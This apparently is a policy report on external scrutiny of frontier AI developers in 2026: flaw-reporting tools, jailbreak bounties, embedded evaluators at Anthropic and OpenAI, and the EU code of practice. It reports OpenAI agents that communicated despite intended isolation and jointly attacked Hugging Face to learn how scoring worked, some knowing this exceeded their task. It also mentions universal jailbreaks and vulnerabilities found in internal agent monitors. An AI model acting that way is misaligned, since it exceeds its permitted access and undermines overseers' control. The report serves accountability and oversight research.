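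Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found little sign that developers passed reports to their competitors. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that a conscientious researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations, which could take a day or more of filling in forms.

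They built a tool to replace the dozen forms with one. The user first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the user to the proper authorities, since even holding the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the user fills in at least six fields, and the tool produces a report in a standard format and suggests recipients. The team consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

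When the team released the tool in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, not yet to every affected developer as intended. The tool doesn't keep the reports, because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a tempting target for attackers. A full coordination centre would find it hard to avoid having such a collection, since it has to hold each report while developers fix the flaw.

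### What outsiders contribute and what they can't see

A company's safety team can't be as varied as its customers. For instance, outside researchers have found weaknesses in how models handle less widely spoken languages, and an artist documented the plagiarism at Midjourney. Outside researchers also study models in actual use, where some harms first appear.

These researchers also find serious flaws in misuse protections. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. The developers could have tried the same combinations. Like CAISI's findings on ChatGPT Agent, this counts against relying on developers alone. However, Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and so has some stake in the demand for outside testing.

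Researchers who have signed nothing can also publish what they like, whereas contracts that give evaluators inside access may restrict them.

Researchers who test models without a company's agreement are limited to black-box access. They can't examine a model before its release or one that a company uses only internally. The developer may change or withdraw the model during a study, which makes the results hard to repeat. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld its own bad results. An outsider with an account can prove that a safeguard fails by getting past it once, but a failed attack is little evidence that the safeguard works.

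These researchers also have limited computing power. Hatheway's (2026) opinion article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* puts the private sector's share of the world's AI computing power at nearly 80% and reports that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into industry. The computing figure probably understates the gap between a university and a developer, because a few companies own much of the private share, while universities worldwide split the rest with governments.

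Some tests require little money or hardware. A researcher who tries to jailbreak a model through a public account uses the developer's machines and pays only the usage fees. But researchers need a lot of their own hardware to run the largest open-weight models, and long tests of AI agents are expensive no matter whose machines they run on.

The main American public programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing and other resources. Some of the support is credit donated by AI developers. This lowers researchers' costs but does little for their independence, since a researcher spending a company's credit on that company's models presumably still has to obey its terms. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* announced a package that included the CREATE AI Act,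 a bill to make NAIRR permanent. The act would help most if it paid for machines that the developers don't control.

### Would a safe harbour shelter attackers?

Developers wrote their terms to deter misuse, and they can object that any exception for researchers gives attackers an excuse. Someone caught extracting weapons instructions could claim to be doing safety research.

Longpre and colleagues reply that legal protection would depend on what people did, not on what they called themselves. A court could check afterwards whether the supposed researcher had reported the flaw, respected other people's data and kept dangerous details confidential. Extortion wouldn't be protected, just as it isn't under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* for security research. A company also can't waive the criminal law. Terms of service are less likely to deter attackers than academics, so the present rules may mostly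 deter good-faith researchers.

This argument is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account suspensions. A court can take a year to decide whether someone acted in good faith, while a developer has to decide quickly whether to cut off a user who is asking about nerve agents. A researcher and someone planning a poisoning may type the same thing. The paper acknowledges that telling them apart is difficult, which is why it suggests vetting researchers in advance.

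Vetting is feasible, at least for organisations, since Anthropic already vets the life sciences company that it exempts from its biology classifiers. But vetting favours people with institutional backing, and an artist like Southen might struggle to find a sponsor. Brundage and colleagues favour narrower safe harbours that apply only to those who follow established good practice, and that still leave injured people someone to hold liable. For biological and chemical weapons, where a single successful test can produce something dangerous, the narrower version seems right. There seems to be less reason to require a sponsor for someone studying plagiarism or political bias.

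### What companies and Congress have adopted

As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. To report jailbreaks for biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, researchers must be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing even repaired flaws without the company's consent. It is doubtful whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same flaw, so these programmes work against notifying every affected developer.

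Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Those buttons let users complain about a particular answer but not explain the jailbreak method that produced it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

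Anthropic has gone further in cybersecurity. Anyone may report a cyber jailbreak of its Fable 5 model without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic. The work is unpaid, but the terms are otherwise close to what the researchers had been asking for. Anthropic set up the channel after the government's intervention over Fable 5 in June. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why the open channel covers cyber jailbreaks but not biological ones. Their explanation fits the timing, though secrecy is also easier to justify for a jailbreak that yields weapons instructions.

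Congress has taken up the reporting half of the researchers' programme. Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) on 18 June, and the House Science Committee approved it that month. Under the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop common definitions and a national database of AI flaws, and reporting would be voluntary. The bill's definition of a flaw matches the one in the FLARE-AI paper almost word for word, so the researchers clearly had some influence on the drafting.

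The same committee had approved a similar bill in September 2024. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) that the bill would cost $3 million over five years, so expense was probably not the main obstacle to passing it. The 2026 text contains no legal protection for researchers, so someone could report a flaw to the national database and still lose the account they used to find it.

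## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

A researcher with a customer account can't see how a developer trained its model. In 2026 a few third-party evaluators began working in developers' offices, with access to internal material. These evaluators could eventually know nearly as much about a model as its developer does, but the developers decide how much access to give them.

### What a model's outputs can't reveal

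Academics argued for inside access before these arrangements existed. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that an auditor who sees only a model's outputs can't examine it thoroughly. An auditor with the weights can remove the refusal training, search for attacks more efficiently than by guessing at prompts, and study what happens inside the model as it answers. Casper and colleagues also favour access to material outside the model, such as training data, code and the developer's own test results, which helps an auditor decide what to test.

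Only internal records can show, for instance, whether a company's AI development is speeding up, because customers can question only the models the company releases, and it decides when to release them. For about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

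*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box testing the minimum for an informative audit, because the auditor observes what the system does in practice and can use the same method on any model. Black-box testing also carries fewer risks than deeper access. A company's records may be incomplete or selected by its staff, so an auditor who reads them should still run the model. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since black-box testing can be necessary without being enough.

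### How access widened

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to think of it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described its early work as informal pilots and research collaborations, all under confidentiality agreements, and didn't claim to provide meaningful oversight.

By October 2025, METR was checking a company's reasoning as well as its models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of publications.

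In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating research. It published its original review and an updated version that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

That month METR also published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the danger that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine unpublished evidence about how the companies control their agents. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about how they use AI at work. It gave each company a private report, and each company could then decide what unpublished evidence of its own METR was allowed to disclose. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's statement that the companies had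 "no editorial control".

The terms were tighter again in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without its usual restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text, as METR (2026) discloses at the top of its summary. Readers can allow for that condition, but they can't tell whether the review changed the text.

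### The Hugging Face inquiry

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave outsiders their first close look at a serious incident inside OpenAI. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), along with a detailed account of their working conditions.

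The investigators had expected to spend two days at OpenAI, but they pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. During the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board where the attack was organised. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had sent it. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

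They saw about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't directly retrieve data from OpenAI's systems or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free credit for OpenAI's models.

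The team found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway.

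This was far more than outsiders could have learned from a released model. It also depended on OpenAI being willing to extend access beyond the original two days. Wijk and colleagues write that the return visits significantly expanded and changed their report. If OpenAI had refused, they would have had to rely on less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually saw, all selected by the company under investigation.

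The inquiry covered seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had published beforehand, and OpenAI added the last, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreed scope left out:

- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were any good.

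Some of these omissions are understandable. METR had warned in July that a full investigation, including of whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reports. But the question of a broader pattern became important in November, when California sued OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The inquiry can't confirm or refute his allegation.

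Three people also couldn't read that many transcripts in six days, since many were millions of words or word fragments long. They delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents missed data, reported differences that didn't exist and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators found no case in which the model had lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the result "not exactly a complete study". (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The investigators had already acknowledged most of these limitations, and without the AI tools they would have learned much less in six days.

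OpenAI could redact any unpublished information apart from the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited the published version to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private report had more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

The evaluators also admit that, while drafting, they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. Still, the claim that evaluators soften their work to preserve access is usually speculative, and here the evaluators confirm that concern about future access had some influence.

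### The September pledges

In a 12 September essay calling for slower development, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, outsiders such as METR could verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and assess how well its models are aligned, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

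Six days later Anthropic announced its first partner, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, but that Anthropic thought the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term.

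On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they said, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with those companies, and no payment should depend on its findings.

The letter doesn't forbid developers from paying for evaluations, so Anthropic's funding of Accenture is not in itself a breach. Whether Accenture meets the second condition depends on what else it sells to Anthropic, or sells jointly with Anthropic. Large consulting firms make money by helping clients adopt AI, so the condition could exclude many of the organisations big enough to do this work.

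### The terms at Anthropic

Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the talks, according to a person familiar with them. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the result, which Anthropic announced on 15 October.

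Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design of its models. Anthropic worries that details of the design could leak because evaluators may also work with its rivals, but it says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

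Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Other partners get less. Anthropic has three levels of access:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, works on these terms.
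2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
3. Evaluators have employee-like access, with similar publication rights to the second level. This is METR's arrangement.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can. It admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

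### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI named its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment, or the controls on them or their successors. It will look for this behaviour during training, testing and OpenAI's internal use, and examine whether the company could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its own limits publicly as essential to the agreement. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not just because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

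Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is running a pilot to check whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough to catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of these agreements. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations also plan a longer assessment in early 2027.

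METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on an agreement about its scope. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the first assessment is "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

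Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It will use its own platform to monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. This is useful, but it sounds more like helping to build safeguards than checking them.

All four may publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

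| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture (Faculty) at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Risks, incidents and company practices | Model evaluations and red-teaming | Whether models subvert alignment or controls | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Misbehaviour in one large training run; monitoring still under discussion | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
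| **Duration** | Unclear | Investment planned over five years | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks from early December |
| **Access** | Close to that of internal risk teams, without architecture, customer data or privileged material | More limited than METR's | Agreed models, periods and questions, with some training data and records | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records for that run | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
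| **Interviewees** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Unclear | OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Unclear | Unclear | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| **Redaction** | Narrow categories, open to public challenge | Unclear | Confidential material, but not for being unfavourable | Confidential material | Confidential material | Intellectual property and other non-public material |
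| **Funding** | METR's own | Anthropic pays; Accenture also invests | Unclear | Unclear | METR takes no payment | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| **Publication** | No company veto | More limited than METR's | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Some findings | Allowed after redaction | Transluce controls the text, but nothing on internal-only models |
| **Sources** | CNA, Clubic, The Straits Times | CNA, The Straits Times | Apollo Research, thezvi, UA.News | Mother Jones, ITPro, WXPR | thezvi, WXPR | Transluce, Mother Jones |

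METR works at both companies, so its expertise can't explain why its job at Anthropic is so much broader. OpenAI divided the work among four organisations, which may give it a wider range of methods. But as thezvi points out, none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That was one of the two things Amodei had promised evaluators could do at Anthropic.

The table simplifies OpenAI's rule about conversations with staff. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was off during part of a training run. Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not whether it was trivial or disastrous.

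The restriction on Transluce is harder to defend. Embedding evaluators is valuable largely because models can misbehave inside a company before anyone outside can test them. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about any such model. The complete findings go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can act on them, but the public will have to trust that it does.

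### Redactions at Anthropic

METR's November report on the pace of development at Anthropic shows that redactions can be a problem even when a company cooperates. Anthropic gave METR what METR called "unprecedented access to internal data", but METR said that the redactions prevented it from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration in development. The work began before Anthropic's embedded programme and is separate from it.

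Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that an exact explanation of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

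This argument is reasonable but difficult to test. Safety and commercial concerns could each lead to the same cuts, so an outsider can't tell which mattered more. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Faster progress might please investors but alarm people who worry about safety, so it isn't obvious which findings a company in that position would prefer to hide.

A third party could read the unredacted text and judge whether each redaction was necessary. METR does a little of this when it states whether redactions affected its conclusions, but it wrote the report itself and works at the company's invitation.

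### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators.

According to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher. In September its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages for their chats with this person. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

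Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had made public. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

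The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

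Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information it thinks the researchers passed on. Disappearing messages are consistent with both a leak and ordinary caution. Both accounts could be partly true if someone shared a protected detail because they thought an evaluator needed it.

The suspected leak concerned model architecture, the same kind of information that Anthropic withholds from METR by default. The three researchers had warned inside OpenAI that new architectures could make models more capable but harder to understand and control. If they are right, the companies' most valuable trade secret is also evidence about whether their monitoring will keep working. A blanket ban on sharing architecture protects the secret but keeps that evidence from outside evaluators. Anthropic's case-by-case exception is probably better, although Anthropic decides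 when to use it.

The dismissals also make it harder for evaluators to learn from staff. A careful employee at OpenAI now has a reason to tell outsiders less than the rules permit, particularly if Korbak's account is right and nobody explained what was allowed. OpenAI said in the same statement that it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising their contracts.

### Was the access "employee-like"?

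All three former employees saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its evaluators have to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks talking to employees matters because they tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. Evaluators can't request records about a problem they don't know exists.

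OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. They can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

Outside evaluators can have deep access and still have less than an employee. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. Its account is nearly conclusive for its own case, since it agreed to the terms and has little reason to belittle them. The limits on Apollo's and METR's work show that their access also falls short of an employee's. Altman's pledge remained unfulfilled in November, though the pilots may lead to access closer to what he promised.

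METR had proposed a more demanding standard in October, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Ideally, evaluators would also have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Anthropic's agreement comes much closer to this standard than OpenAI's agreements do, but Anthropic has made it with only one organisation.

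### Whether there are enough evaluators

METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That is a lot for a non-profit, but small compared with the $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend over five years.

A shortage of specialists may limit METR more than money does. Clubic lists expertise first among Anthropic's requirements for an evaluator, including an understanding of how a test can go wrong when a model only pretends to be aligned. Three people carried out the Hugging Face inquiry, and two spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to a report published in October. A few specialists can evidently find things that a much larger company has missed. But training many more of them quickly would be difficult, and developers want to hire the same people.

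METR is already very busy. Between 22 September and 5 November it published a test of Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report and the study of OpenAI's monitoring, and it also placed a team at Anthropic. A mistake in its methods could affect the public's view of both companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

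Confidentiality makes the shortage worse. METR's team at Anthropic works in isolation, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. METR also sorts its information into six levels of secrecy (METR, 2026). These precautions are necessary because METR holds the secrets of competing companies. Attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the precautions also prevent specialists from freely using what they learned at one developer when they work at another.

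People who move between evaluators and developers bring useful knowledge with them, but they may also go easy on a former or future employer. OpenAI's protocol provides for disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A longer cooling-off period offers more protection but leaves fewer people available, which is a real drawback in such a small field.

Critics have questioned METR's independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but it does accept free access and credits from developers, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Free credits are less troubling than a fee, but an evaluator that depends on them could not easily replace any that a company withdrew.

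Goodfire's ties to OpenAI are more directly commercial. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information relayed by thezvi, and Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence. But a company that might sell itself or its software to OpenAI has more reason than a non-profit to keep the relationship friendly.

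## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

METR works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation, whereas the European Union requires some scrutiny of developers by law. Since August 2025, developers that offer the most capable models in the EU have had to assess and reduce the risks of those models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them if they don't. European lawmakers set these broad duties but didn't design any safeguards, leaving independent experts and the companies to work out the rest.

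### Who does what under the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties for model developers cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to:

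- evaluate the model, including by attacking it on purpose;
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against attackers.

A duty to mitigate risk doesn't specify how good a classifier has to be. The code of practice supplies some of the missing detail until harmonised standards exist. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as a voluntary tool. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others have to show it some other way.

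A developer that signs the safety chapter then writes its own framework, explaining how it will assess risks, how much risk it will accept and which safeguards it will use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is one example. The AI Office, part of the Commission, judges whether the developer has done enough. Developers still design the safeguards and make the first decision about acceptable risk, but a public body can reject that decision.

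The AI Office's standard comes partly from the industry, though. According to the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least "the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Companies invented much of the state of the art in AI safeguards. If one developer builds a better classifier, the others may have to match it, so a voluntary improvement can become almost an obligation. But if the leading companies all relaxed their practices at once, the AI Office would have a weaker basis for requesting stronger safeguards.

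### Nine months of drafting

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts in September 2024 to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 participants could comment in plenary sessions and workshops (Euronews, 2025). The experts ran four working groups, three of them on systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group on technical safeguards. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter say they have experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

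The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). Participants commented on each draft before the experts wrote the next. For the last round, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set out plans to gather views through an online survey, working group meetings and separate workshops for developers.

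The drafting of the code is a fair test of Schmidt's claim that nobody outside the industry can understand what is possible. A group of mostly outsiders wrote detailed rules for the most capable models in nine months, and most of the leading developers agreed to follow them. But the rules cover process, such as when to test and what to document, and the group didn't have to build a working filter. The group also had the developers' advice throughout, which some critics think was too much.

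### What happened to external evaluation

The code's rule on outside testing is the one most directly relevant to who checks a safeguard. The March 2025 draft made it a separate commitment. Developers would have to obtain independent outside assessments before putting a model on the market, unless they could show that the model was safe enough not to need them. They would also have to help outsiders explore the model after its release.

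In the final text, the rule on testing before release moved to Appendix 3.5, among the instructions for carrying out evaluations. Developers must still bring in independent external evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it can demonstrate that its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the code, or if it can't find a suitably qualified evaluator.

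The duty therefore survived the intense lobbying of the last months of drafting, although it became less prominent. How much it achieves depends on the exemptions. A developer shows that two models are similarly safe partly by comparing their benchmark scores, which makes sense for a minor update. Similar safety should be hard to show for a model that is clearly more capable than any before it, and outside testing matters most for such models.

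The exemption for a lack of evaluators could be the larger one. Skilled evaluators are scarce, so if ten companies look for one in the same month, some may truthfully report that they found nobody suitable. The exemption is hard to avoid, since the alternative would be to forbid a release because of a labour shortage or to accept an evaluator who doesn't know what to look for. But the rule then depends on somebody training more evaluators, which the code can't ensure. The developer also chooses its own evaluator.

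Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that the AI Act itself requires outside testing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation but doesn't mention outsiders. The difference matters little for companies that have signed the code. For a company that hasn't signed, the Commission would have to argue that evaluation without outsiders is inadequate, and the company could dispute that in court.

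### Two opposite complaints

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published an investigation based on interviews and lobby papers. They concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting of the code and had weakened the rules for advanced AI. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the firms that the two groups say had privileged access.

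In June the groups took a further complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. They accused the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting of having conflicts of interest, according to Kroet (2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Near the end of that month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*) wrote that the Commission had given a small number of leading American companies privileged access as the text neared completion.

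The day before the two campaign groups filed the complaint, Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported them as saying that the Commission had not responded to them. Virkkunen's remarks on the final text in July came closest to a public answer. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs," she said in a press release quoted by ASIS International. She presumably meant to praise an open process, and the "stakeholders" included academics and campaigners. But her next sentence invited developers to sign, so critics may understandably have thought she had the companies' needs in mind.

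Separate workshops for developers are defensible because the experts needed to know what a company can realistically test before a release, and only the companies could tell them. The lack of a similar opportunity for other participants to reply is harder to defend, since a company may call a test impractical just because it would prefer not to run it. Publishing a record of the developers' workshops would have let other specialists challenge such claims while still giving the experts the information they needed.

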